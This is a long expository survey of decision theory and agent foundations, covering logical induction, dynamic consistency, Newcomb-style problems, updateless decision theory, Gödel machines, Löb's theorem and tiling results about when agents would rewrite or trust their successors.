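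The algorithm is far too slow to use. It tries one set of prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences traded. With 30 sentences, there can be about a billion combinations. It also can't be directed at a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and it finds new theories only by running through every efficient way of detecting patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues intend it as a theoretical ideal. It shows that an agent can keep changing its mind through thought alone without being exploitable by efficient traders, but it is little help in judging whether a particular change of mind is a good one.

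### A Bayesian reading

A logical inductor's prices change when new proofs arrive, but also when new traders join the pool or existing ones gain more money to trade with. Sam Eisenstat has given a construction in which these changes can be interpreted as Bayesian updates, even though they don't look like conditionalization.

Reflection suggests how such a reading could work. An agent that satisfied van Fraassen's formula exactly could treat its own later price for a sentence as evidence, and conditionalizing on that price would give it a credence equal to the price. A logical inductor approximates the formula only in the long run and with limited precision. Its early prices may also be incoherent, so they can't serve as the Bayesian's prior. That prior would have to give some probability to worlds in which theorems are false, like those that Pettigrew's student hasn't yet ruled out.

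Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if a logical inductor conditionalizes on a new axiom in the ordinary way, the resulting prices form a logical inductor for the old axioms plus the new one.

### Testing hypotheses about what to do

Logical induction is a theory of credences and doesn't tell an agent how to act. Extending it to decisions is difficult partly because an agent can't settle bets about what would have happened if it had chosen differently. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer avoid this problem by judging an agent only by the rewards it actually receives.

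Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward that option will bring. A hypothesis recommends an option for each decision and promises a specific reward for taking it. To count as rational, the agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if an efficiently computable hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis by following its recommendations. The agent may go on making lower estimates only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further behind the promises.

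For example, suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure reward of 0.4 or a ticket that pays 1 if a digit of π too remote for it to compute is even. Each round uses a different digit, and about half of the digits are even. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.6. The ticket pays about 0.5 on average, so after 100 tests the hypothesis has fallen about 10 short of its promises, and the agent can disregard it. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket but promises only 0.45. Its rewards are higher than promised on average, so the agent can't reject it and must eventually raise its own estimate to at least 0.45. Because the agent's estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, the agent must then earn at least 0.45 per round in the long run, which it can't do by always taking the sure 0.4.

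A hypothesis can also recommend whatever a rival decision procedure would choose. The agent can then test the rival without first expecting it to do better, which an agent with an immodest rule would never do. The agent can make these tests increasingly rare, so that they lower its average performance very little. But it sometimes has to act on advice it currently considers bad, which is dangerous if some mistakes can't be undone.

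## Decision procedures that would choose to replace themselves

An agent sometimes has a reason to replace its decision procedure before it has tested any alternative, because its current beliefs and values lead it to expect better results if it decides differently later. Such an agent violates dynamic consistency, as Ortoleva's tester did, because it no longer prefers what its earlier plan prescribed when it reaches a later choice.

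For agents that maximise expected utility, the derivation of conditionalization from dynamic consistency is short. Suppose plans a and b have the same payoffs if E is false. Those payoffs cancel when the agent compares the plans, so it prefers a today exactly when

P(E) × [EU(a | E) − EU(b | E)] > 0,

where EU(a | E) is the expected utility of a by the agent's present credences conditional on E. If P(E) is positive, an agent that conditionalizes will have the same preference after learning E. If it moves to any other credences, some pair of plans will change places. A ticket on H, priced between the old conditional credence and the new credence, will turn from a bad buy into a good one or the reverse. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton published a theorem to this effect in 1993, and Paolo Ghirardato another in 2002. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, summarise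 Ghirardato's result as showing that conditionalization is the only dynamically consistent update under standard axioms for expected utility.

The derivation assumes that the agent has a single prior and that nothing it does after learning E changes its payoff if E is false. Cautious agents who don't know the probabilities violate the first assumption, and the second fails if an opponent can predict the agent's choices.

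### A cautious agent and an urn

Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A cautious agent may keep a set of priors, one for each possible number of black balls from 0 to 60, instead of settling on one probability of drawing black. It can then value a bet by its lowest expected payoff under any of these priors.

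Suppose ticket A pays $90 if a randomly drawn ball is black or yellow, and ticket B pays $90 if it is red or yellow. Ticket A is worth $60 on every prior, but ticket B is worth only $30 if all 60 of the black or yellow balls are black. The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditionalizes each prior on this.

| Ticket | Worst expected payoff before | Worst expected payoff after "not yellow" |
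| --- | --- | --- |
| A (black or yellow) | $60 | $0 |
| B (red or yellow) | $30 | $30 |

Ticket A now pays only if the ball is black, and there may be no black balls. The agent therefore switches its preference from A to B, although both tickets pay $90 if the ball is yellow.

A trader who knows these preferences, and who learns only what the agent learns, can profit from them. He gives the agent ticket B, then offers ticket A in exchange for B and $1. If the ball is yellow, the agent collects $90 but is $1 worse off than if it had kept B. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent pays another $1 to swap back and is $2 worse off.

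One older response is to plan by foresight, as the professor with the corrupt dean did when she reasoned backward from the last offer. Economists associate this approach with a 1955 paper by Robert Strotz. A foresighted agent knows it would swap back, so it keeps B and pays nothing. But if the agent must choose between the tickets after hearing whether the ball is yellow, it knows it will end up with B, which it now values at $30. If it can choose without hearing, it will take A, which it values at $60. It would therefore pay up to $30 to remain ignorant, which Good's theorem shows a conditionalizing agent with a single prior would never do.

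Edward McClennen defended another response, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent swaps to A and keeps it after learning that the ball isn't yellow, because that was the plan. The agent needs no lock or outside enforcement. Its resolve could be an inner commitment that overrides its later preference, or its later preference could take the plan into account.

### Updates that depend on the plan

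*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives update rules with the latter effect. The agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, selected according to its preferences, the evidence, the options it had and the one it chose. In the urn, an agent that chose A can drop every prior with fewer than 15 black balls. After it learns that the ball is not yellow, the lowest remaining probability of black is 15/45, and the lowest probability of red is 30/90, both 1/3. Ticket A's worst case is then no worse than B's, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan.

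An agent that had chosen between a plain bet on red and a plain bet on black would have picked red, and would still prefer it after learning that the ball is not yellow. It can keep all its priors. Two agents with the same priors and the same evidence can therefore end up with different beliefs about how many balls are black, because they were offered different bets. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms that make such updates easy to carry out, but the updates still depend on the options or the earlier choice, so the agent has no update rule in the strict sense.

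Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of learning with sets of probabilities, makes a similar sacrifice. When the agent learns E, it attaches to each prior the expected payoff from the cases that E has excluded. If n balls are black, yellow has probability (60 − n)/90, so the excluded cases add 60 − n dollars to each ticket's value. Ticket A can still pay on black, which adds n dollars, for a total of $60 whatever n is. Ticket B can still pay on red, which adds $30, for a total of 90 − n dollars, or $30 at worst. The agent ranks the tickets as it did before the draw, but only because it counts money it would have won if the ball had been yellow.

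These repairs are plausible accounts of how a cautious agent should act, but less plausible accounts of what it should believe, because neither the tickets on offer nor the payoff on yellow is evidence about the number of black balls.

### Statistical rules that nobody would follow

Cautious rules cause the same problem in statistics. A minimax-regret rule for choosing a medical treatment minimises the largest expected shortfall, across every possible pair of success rates, relative to giving everyone the better treatment. Suppose a trial assigns 1,100 patients by coin flips. Treatment X succeeds in 550 of 1,000 cases and treatment Y in 99 of 100. The rule multiplies each treatment's number of patients by the amount by which its success rate exceeds one half. X scores 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 and Y scores 100 × 0.49 = 49, so the rule selects X.

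Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, ask what a person would have to believe to follow this rule after seeing the data. A minimax-regret rule is also the best rule for at least one prior, called least favourable. Lim and Park prove that under every least favourable prior in this problem, the success rates are certain to differ by one fixed amount, about 2.3 percentage points for 1,100 patients. The data suggest a difference of 44 points with a standard error of less than 2. The example, from the economist Jörg Stoye, is extreme because coin flips would almost never divide patients so unevenly. But in Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 patients, the rule also disagrees with an ordinary significance test fairly often when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

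Their own criterion is a version of planning by foresight. Before the trial, the agent estimates how likely each possible result is and decides which set of beliefs it will use after each one. These sets can be confidence regions, for example, and the agent need not derive them from a prior by Bayes' rule. For each plan, the agent finds the worst case within each set, then averages these worst cases over the possible results. It chooses the plan with the best average. When the results arrive, the agent will still prefer what the plan prescribes for them.

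The criterion restores consistency in the urn example by changing the earlier preference. Suppose the agent gives yellow a probability of 1/3 and expects to use all its conditionalized priors after "not yellow". Ticket B is then worth 1/3 × $90 + 2/3 × $30 = $50, and ticket A is worth 1/3 × $90 + 2/3 × $0 = $30. The agent prefers B from the start, but it gives up the known two-thirds chance of winning that made A attractive.

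### Newcomb's problem

Agents with a single prior and no particular caution can also want to replace their decision procedures. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

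Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the closed box, and taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000 either way, so the agent takes both. Agents who do this receive

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

on average, while those who take only the closed box average $990,000.

Now suppose the agent can rewrite its decision procedure on Monday, the predictor examines it on Tuesday, and the agent chooses on Wednesday. The rewrite is a cause of the prediction, so by causal decision theory's own standard, becoming an agent that will take one box is worth $979,000 more than staying the same. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a theory that recommends switching to another as "in some sense inconsistent".

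But the agent would not always become a one-boxer. If the predictor examined it on Sunday, a rewrite on Monday comes too late to influence the prediction. By the agent's causal reasoning, a successor that took one box would then lose $1,000. So the best successor it can design checks when the examination took place, and takes one box if the prediction depends causally on the rewrite and both boxes otherwise. This successor averages $990,000 against the Tuesday predictor and $11,000 against the Sunday predictor, although the two are equally accurate.

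Defenders of causal decision theory can accept all of this. They can say that if someone pays a large prize for becoming an agent that turns down $1,000, it makes sense to become one, but that doesn't make turning down the money a good choice when the choice comes. This reply explains why the rewrite is rational, but defenders who give it concede that the theory gives its followers a reason to stop following it.

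Another argument more directly attacks the case for taking both boxes, which relies on the principle that one shouldn't choose an act one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* reports Arif Ahmed's argument that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Ahmed describes puzzles in which causal decision theorists seem to violate the sequence version. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz considers a case in which some forms of causal decision theory let an agent choose a plan that it can't then rationally carry out, even though its basic desires are stable and it learns nothing relevant about the world in between.

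Evidential decision theory, the main rival, evaluates an act by the expected utility conditional on performing it. Its followers take one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. But if both boxes are transparent, an agent that can see the million has nothing more to learn about it, and so takes both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories almost always see an empty box.

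### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging makes the conflict between plan and choice as sharp as possible. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying has an expected gain of

1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45.

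An agent that has seen heads and updated on it compares losing $10 with losing nothing, and refuses.

Conditionalization doesn't protect the agent here, because what the agent does after heads determines what it gets after tails. The theorem about dynamic consistency assumes there are no such connections. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an encyclopedia entry on the website LessWrong, explains that whether an agent would commit itself to paying depends on when it gets the chance.

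| When the agent can commit | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the predictor examines it | Commits | Commits |
| After the examination, before seeing the coin | Refuses | Commits |
| After seeing heads | Refuses | Refuses |

The middle row assumes that the evidential agent considers its choice strongly correlated with the prediction. The table also assumes that the agent is sure it isn't one of the predictor's simulations, since an agent unsure of this might pay in every row.

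Planning by foresight doesn't help. A foresighted agent knows that it will refuse to hand over the $10 after heads, so before the examination it would pay up to $45 for a device that forces it to, while an agent that would hand over the $10 anyway doesn't need the device.

The problem can arise without a perfect predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a card game with the same structure. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own penalties give him a reason to be honest, and he is good at reasoning about Alice. Showing a low card brings p to 0, so Alice loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever it is. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows a card, p stays at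 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. To get this lower average, she has to keep low cards hidden, even though showing one would save her 25 cents in that round.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the policy, a function from possible observations to acts, that has the highest expected value under its prior, without first conditioning on what it has observed. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays after heads because the policy of doing so has an expected value of $45, and it needs no device to make it pay.

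An updateless agent still uses its observations. Offered the coin observer's $1.20 bet, it would accept after a head and decline after a tail, just as she does. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argue that choosing policies is never worse than conditioning on observations, because an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions, but the reverse isn't true.

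In Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent on observing o chooses the act a that maximises

E(utility | my policy prescribes a after o),

where E is the expectation under the prior. This considers one observation at a time, which can leave the agent badly coordinated with itself. Demski and his co-authors illustrate this with a choice between a red and a green button. The agent chooses once, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). It therefore presses red if q is below 1/3, and two such choices earn it $5 when it could have had $10.

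UDT 1.1, which Dai introduced in 2010, chooses the whole policy π that maximises

E(utility | my policy is π).

The agent now compares $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for the mixed policies, so it presses green. In the formal statement in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the algorithm evaluates every possible policy before it considers its input, then looks up what the best one prescribes for that input. This takes a lot of computation, because two acts and only 30 possible observations already give about a billion policies.

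How much an updateless agent should respond to evidence depends on how others respond to its policy. Demski and colleagues consider a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the predictor first shows the agent some practice tosses. Suppose that after tails the predictor considers only what the agent would have done given those same tosses. Paying is then worthwhile if the probability of heads is below 10/11. An agent that has seen ten heads in ten practice tosses puts the chance of another at 11/12, so it should refuse. Suppose instead that the predictor pays $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless of the tosses it has seen, because the coin is fair on average.

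### Trusting an early prior

An updateless agent bases every decision on its prior, so a mistake in the prior can affect everything it does. *Embedded Agency* says the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. The physics student, for example, had no policy for general relativity. The difficulty is worse for agents that reason over time. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so Demski and colleagues question whether such an agent should keep the commitments it would have made at the start.

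Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that learning trades off against strategic advantage. He uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who adapts to her opponent avoids a crash, but her opponent can then win by committing to go straight. She may instead commit first, before she has thought carefully about what her opponent is like. If each driver starts out confident that the other will swerve, both commit and they crash.

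Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it reacts to each observation as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but replies that the agent must still use its prior to decide how its actions should depend on what it learns, and it can decide badly. Yudkowsky's point shows that updateless agents needn't stay ignorant, but it doesn't improve their initial judgment.

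One participant in the same discussion suggests a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of calculations but not on observations. This would let the agent learn mathematics freely. But suppose the mugger replaces the coin with the parity of a remote digit of π. Before calculating the digit, the agent would want to commit to paying if it is odd, but after finding that it is odd, the agent would refuse. The participant accepts this loss and expects such cases to be rare. Other ways of dividing information leave other cases in which the agent would want to commit in advance. Soto thinks that only complete updatelessness removes them all, and that no rule independent of the agent's beliefs can determine which information it should act on.

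### Revising the prior with an open mind

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues for a compromise. Demski imagines a mugger who asks the agent for $100 every week, always citing the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have received $10,000 a week for its willingness to pay. An updateless agent that accepts the first time must accept forever, since repeating the payments doesn't change the odds. Demski expects that many readers would feel foolish paying by the hundredth week.

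He also imagines an agent whose prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the original mugging takes place on Earth, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × $45 = $22.50 under this prior. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $45, the agent should refuse to pay on Earth, even after years without seeing a lizard. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, but a broad prior is likely to contain many possibilities like Lizard World.

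Demski sketches a condition called eventual learning to deal with this. At time t, the agent follows updateless decision theory with the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. Suppose the agent always uses four-week-old beliefs. If the mugger tosses a new coin each week, the agent pays every time, because its old beliefs don't include the result. If the mugger keeps citing one old toss, the agent pays for about four weeks and then stops. It also eventually stops making sacrifices for the lizards. Demski offers the condition mainly to show how updateless agents can fail to learn, and he doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

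The obvious objection is that this agent is dynamically inconsistent. At the start, it can foresee that it will stop paying, and judging by its initial prior, it would rather bind itself to continue. Demski replies that this objection assumes the initial prior is worth trusting. An agent also has a reason to change its procedure if it can see that a broad prior prevents it from learning. He also noted that nobody had proved that updateless agents wouldn't want to modify themselves, though he and his co-authors have since proved this under restrictive assumptions.

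Demski's main argument concerns which prior an agent should be updateless about. Suppose someone wants a machine to make updateless decisions using her own prior, but she has narrowed it down to two candidates and can't tell which is right. Acting on one would be disastrous by the standards of the other. She wouldn't want the machine to act forever on an even mixture of the two if it could find out which was hers. Demski thinks people are in the machine's position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* explains that, in the original proposal of open-minded updatelessness, the agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to choose priors.

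Soto considers this a way of choosing among partial commitments and doesn't think it removes the trade-off. That seems right, because an open-minded agent can still regret a revision by the standards of its earlier prior. But the two kinds of regret don't deserve equal weight. An agent that refuses to pay after a coin toss it knew to be fair is abandoning a plan based on a good description of the problem. If it stops making sacrifices for imaginary lizards, it is correcting a bad description. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs a standard for judging priors that its starting prior doesn't supply, and Demski acknowledges that such a standard would have to involve more than accuracy.

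## Proving or expecting that a successor can be trusted

An agent that rewrites its decision procedure leaves its later choices to a successor. It usually can't work out those choices in advance, because a successor worth having will find arguments the agent hasn't found. So the agent has to judge the successor by more general facts about how the successor reasons. The strictest policy is to accept a rewrite only after proving it is an improvement.

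### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that follows this policy. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the entire initial program, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function such as total future reward. While the problem solver works, another part of the program, the proof searcher, generates proofs, each paired with a piece of code. If a proof shows that running its code would rewrite the machine in a way that raises expected utility, the machine runs the code. The rewrite can change any part of the program. Schmidhuber notes in *2006* (2007), a history of AI, that it may even destroy the proof searcher.

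The proof must show that making the rewrite now is better than continuing to search for a better one. If a rewrite would gain 5 units of utility, but another hour of searching would probably find one that gains 8, the machine can't prove that it should switch now. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal.

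This optimality is relative to what the axioms can prove. Until the searcher finds a suitable proof, the machine keeps its initial problem solver, however bad it is. Schmidhuber adds that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find one either. But people adopt many improvements without being able to prove they are improvements.

Proof is also a harder standard to meet than it looks. If the rewritten machine will itself act on proofs, the original machine has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, and Löb's theorem limits how far it can do so.

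### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence "T proves A". Someone who trusts T accepts □A → A for every sentence A. Löb showed in 1955 that T itself proves □A → A only if it also proves A:

if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

T can prove a version of this about itself, □(□A → A) → □A. The theorem depends on three facts about provability:

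- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

The following derivation is much like one in Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024). Suppose T proves □A → A. Gödel's method of self-reference produces a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then A", so T proves S ↔ (□S → A).

1. T proves S → (□S → A), from the definition of S.
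2. T therefore proves □S → (□□S → □A), by the first two facts.
3. T proves □S → □□S, by the last fact, so it proves □S → □A.
4. Since T proves □A → A, it also proves □S → A.
5. This is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
6. T therefore proves □S, and by step 4 it proves A.

If A is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □A → A states that T is consistent. Löb's theorem implies that T can't prove this, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

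### Why a parent cannot approve its equal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 what this means for agents that build other agents. *the loebian obstacle and why you should care* restates their argument. A parent that reasons in T wants to achieve a goal G. It considers building a successor that will perform an action b only after proving in T that b leads to G. By inspecting the successor's design, the parent can prove

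the successor does b → □(b leads to G).

Before it approves the design, it wants to prove

the successor does b → b leads to G.

The missing step is □(b leads to G) → (b leads to G). By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this only for actions that it can already prove lead to G. It would have to check every action the successor might take, and then it would have little use for the successor's reasoning. Proving that the successor will reach the parent's own conclusions faster doesn't help, because that is an improvement only if those conclusions are true.

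The parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus every sentence of the form "if T₀ proves A, then A". T₂ adds the corresponding sentences about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent can't approve any successor that acts on whatever T₀ proves. As *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains, an agent that approves successors this way can trust only reasoners strictly weaker than itself. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand rewrites instead of three, but each one still weakens the agent's theory.

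Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted "tiling agents", which approve successors built to the same design, so that the design repeats like a tile. One of the partial solutions they presented, Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, gives parent and successor the same axioms, which mention an unspecified whole number κ. If κ is above 0 and the axioms prove a statement about κ, the agent may infer the same statement about κ − 1. However, the parent's guarantee weakens by one step for each generation it looks ahead. According to *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, the proof-based methods work when an agent passes its goal down a finite chain of successors.

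### Acting on less than a proof of truth

An agent could also avoid the obstacle by changing the conditions under which it may act. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and reports that it has proved A. The machine can't infer A from this report, so it must check every line of the proof, even though it knows how the check will turn out. It has the same problem with its own reasoning if it finds a short proof that an astronomically long proof of A exists.

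A simple remedy is to let the machine also act on a proof of □A. Weaver gives two cases that this doesn't cover. In one, the machine has proved "A or □A". A proof of either half would permit the action, but the machine can't determine which half is true. In the other, it needs to establish that A(n) is true for every number n, but it has proved only that A(n) is provable for every n. It can't infer the first from the second. If A(n) is "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", that inference would amount to a proof of its own theory's consistency.

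Weaver's solution is to add a predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The machine may infer from A that A is assertible, but not the reverse. It also doesn't assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. Weaver proves that the enlarged theory can show that all its own theorems are assertible. This solves both cases if the machine may act on assertible sentences. Given "A or □A", A is assertible whichever half is true. If every A(n) is provable, then every A(n) is assertible, and an axiom implies that "A(n) is true for every n" is assertible too.

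He also proves that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the machine can never prove that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. The wider permission is therefore safe if the axioms are true, but the machine can't establish that they are. A designer who already trusts the axioms can grant the permission, but an agent revising its own rules would need that same trust to justify granting it to itself.

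Ahrenbach studies the corresponding problem for belief. Suppose an agent believes all logical truths and all the consequences of its beliefs, and whenever it believes something, it believes that it does. These assumptions match the three facts about provability, so Löb's theorem holds for the beliefs of any such agent that can form the self-referential sentence S. The standard logic of belief also includes the principle that an agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this principle, so it takes "I believe a contradiction" to be false and therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, then that contradiction is true". By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

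Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid this result by dropping the assumption that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. In both, an agent believes a statement only if it might know the statement, given everything it believes in one logic or everything it knows in the other. Either logic could fairly describe people, who aren't always aware of what they believe. But an agent whose beliefs are exactly the theorems of T can't use this solution, because T proves □A → □□A. The new logics also don't imply that the agent believes its own beliefs are true in general, which it would need to believe to approve a successor that thinks as it does.

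*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) shows how a program can accept a copy of itself without changing its logic. The program answers two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. A program is good if every program in every chain of successors that starts with it accepts the chocolate. The designer wants a good program that accepts many successors.

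The obvious design is a program that accepts the chocolate, and accepts another program Y if T proves that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it would have to prove □(Y is good) → (Y is good) for every Y. This includes programs that refuse chocolate, for which "Y is good" is false, so it would have to prove that T is consistent.

Payor replaces "good" with a different condition, written here as good\*:

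X is good\* if X accepts the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □(Y is good\*).

The definition refers to itself only inside □, which Gödel's method allows. The new program accepts Y if T proves that Y is good\*. The program is good\* if it accepts the chocolate, which it does, and if □(Y is good\*) implies □(Y is good\*), which is trivial. T can prove all this, so the program accepts a copy of itself.

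The program has proved that a proof will exist for each successor it accepts, but not that all its descendants will accept the chocolate. Someone who trusts T can infer that they will by going down the chain and assuming at each step that what T proves is true. The program can't make this inference itself, so Payor's solution, like Weaver's, depends on trust from outside the program.

The solution is also fragile, as Payor acknowledges. The new program accepts the original design as a successor, but it rejects a program that accepts Y based on a proof that "Y is good\*" is provable. To approve that program, T would have to infer □(Y is good\*) from □□(Y is good\*), which it can't do in general.

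### Agents that expect instead of proving

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A logical inductor, for example, comes to trust its own later credences approximately, although it can't prove that they will be accurate. But the absence of this obstacle doesn't show that such agents won't modify themselves. Demski and colleagues set out in March 2025 to prove that some of them won't.

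They divide an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. One moment trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments of an agent that has them trust its later moments, so that the agent never has a motive to change those properties. Whether a set tiles depends on which modifications are available. They also adopt Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean Principle", which is that a theorem about trust should allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do.

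In their model, some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to give particular responses to other observations. Every self-modification has a harmless twin that looks the same from outside. For example, if a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the twin is pretending to do so. The effective policy is the original policy with each self-modification replaced by its twin and each overwritten response replaced by the forced one. It produces the same behaviour without any self-modification.

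Their theorems concern the two versions of updateless decision theory. For UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once, they need one assumption, called policy fairness, that the expected utility of a policy depends only on the effective policy. An environment that punished programs for being written in C++ would be unfair in this sense, but one that punished agents for walking east would be fair, since an agent can walk another way.

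The proof uses the fact that any policy that includes self-modification has the same effective policy as some policy without it. Policy fairness implies that the two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers the self-modifying one. The theorem doesn't rule out self-modification when the agent is indifferent between the two.

Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice, so it never has to trust a decision it will make later. An agent that can work out all its responses in advance also doesn't satisfy the Vingean Principle. An agent that follows UDT 1.0 is a better test because it chooses one action at a time, while uncertain about its other choices.

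Such an agent may want to modify itself if it is badly coordinated, as it can be with the red and green buttons. Demski and colleagues first exclude these cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions is also at least as good when the agent considers it separately. With policy fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modification. But this is close to assuming that the agent approves of its own decisions, and they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

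### Five assumptions

Their main theorem instead tries to derive the agent's trust from its knowledge of how it decides. Suppose a delivery robot can charge its battery on Monday or skip the charge, and on Tuesday it will go over the hill or through the valley. It has the following expected utilities for each pair of actions:

| Monday | Hill on Tuesday | Valley on Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge | 10 | 6 |
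| Skip | 4 | 3 |

On Monday, the robot can also rewrite itself so that it is bound to take a particular route on Tuesday. The theorem states that it will never strictly prefer to do this if five assumptions hold:

- **Limited self-modification.** Each rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't itself a rewrite. The robot can fix Tuesday's route but can't replace its whole program.
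- **Fine-grained fairness.** Charging while fixing the hill route is worth the same as charging, pretending to fix the route, and taking the hill anyway.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The robot is certain that on Tuesday it will do whatever has the highest expected utility by its UDT 1.0 calculation. It needn't know which route that is.
- **Action coordination.** The robot is certain that the best route for Tuesday, considered separately, is also part of the best pair of actions. The red and green buttons can violate this.
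- **Faith in joint argmax.** The "argmax" is the option with the highest value. The robot expects at least as much from "the best Monday action, and whatever route a search for the best pair selects" as it does from the best pair itself.

The proof compares a rewrite step by step with the best action that isn't a rewrite. The table follows a rewrite that skips the charge and fixes the hill route. Each value is at least as high as the one above it.

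| What the robot evaluates on Monday | Value | Reason for the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skip the charge and fix the hill route | 4 | Starting point |
| Skip, pretend to fix the route, and take the hill anyway | 4 | Fine-grained fairness |
| Best Monday action without a rewrite, then the hill | 10 | Skipping was only one option for Monday |
| Best pair of actions | 10 | The hill was only one option for Tuesday |
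| Best Monday action, then whatever the search for the best pair selects | 10 | Faith in joint argmax |
| Best Monday action, then whatever is best for Tuesday considered separately | 10 | Action coordination |
| Best Monday action | 10 | Knowledge of the decision procedure |

The robot is more likely to be tempted by a rewrite that charges the battery and fixes the hill route, since this is worth 10 from the start. Suppose the robot isn't sure how its calculation on Tuesday will come out, and gives a probability of 0.9 to the hill and 0.1 to the valley. Charging without a rewrite is then worth

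0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6,

so the robot would give up as much as 0.4 to fix the route. This robot violates faith in joint argmax, and it wants to bind itself for that reason. The assumption rules out the self-doubt that would give an agent a motive to modify itself, so the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion.

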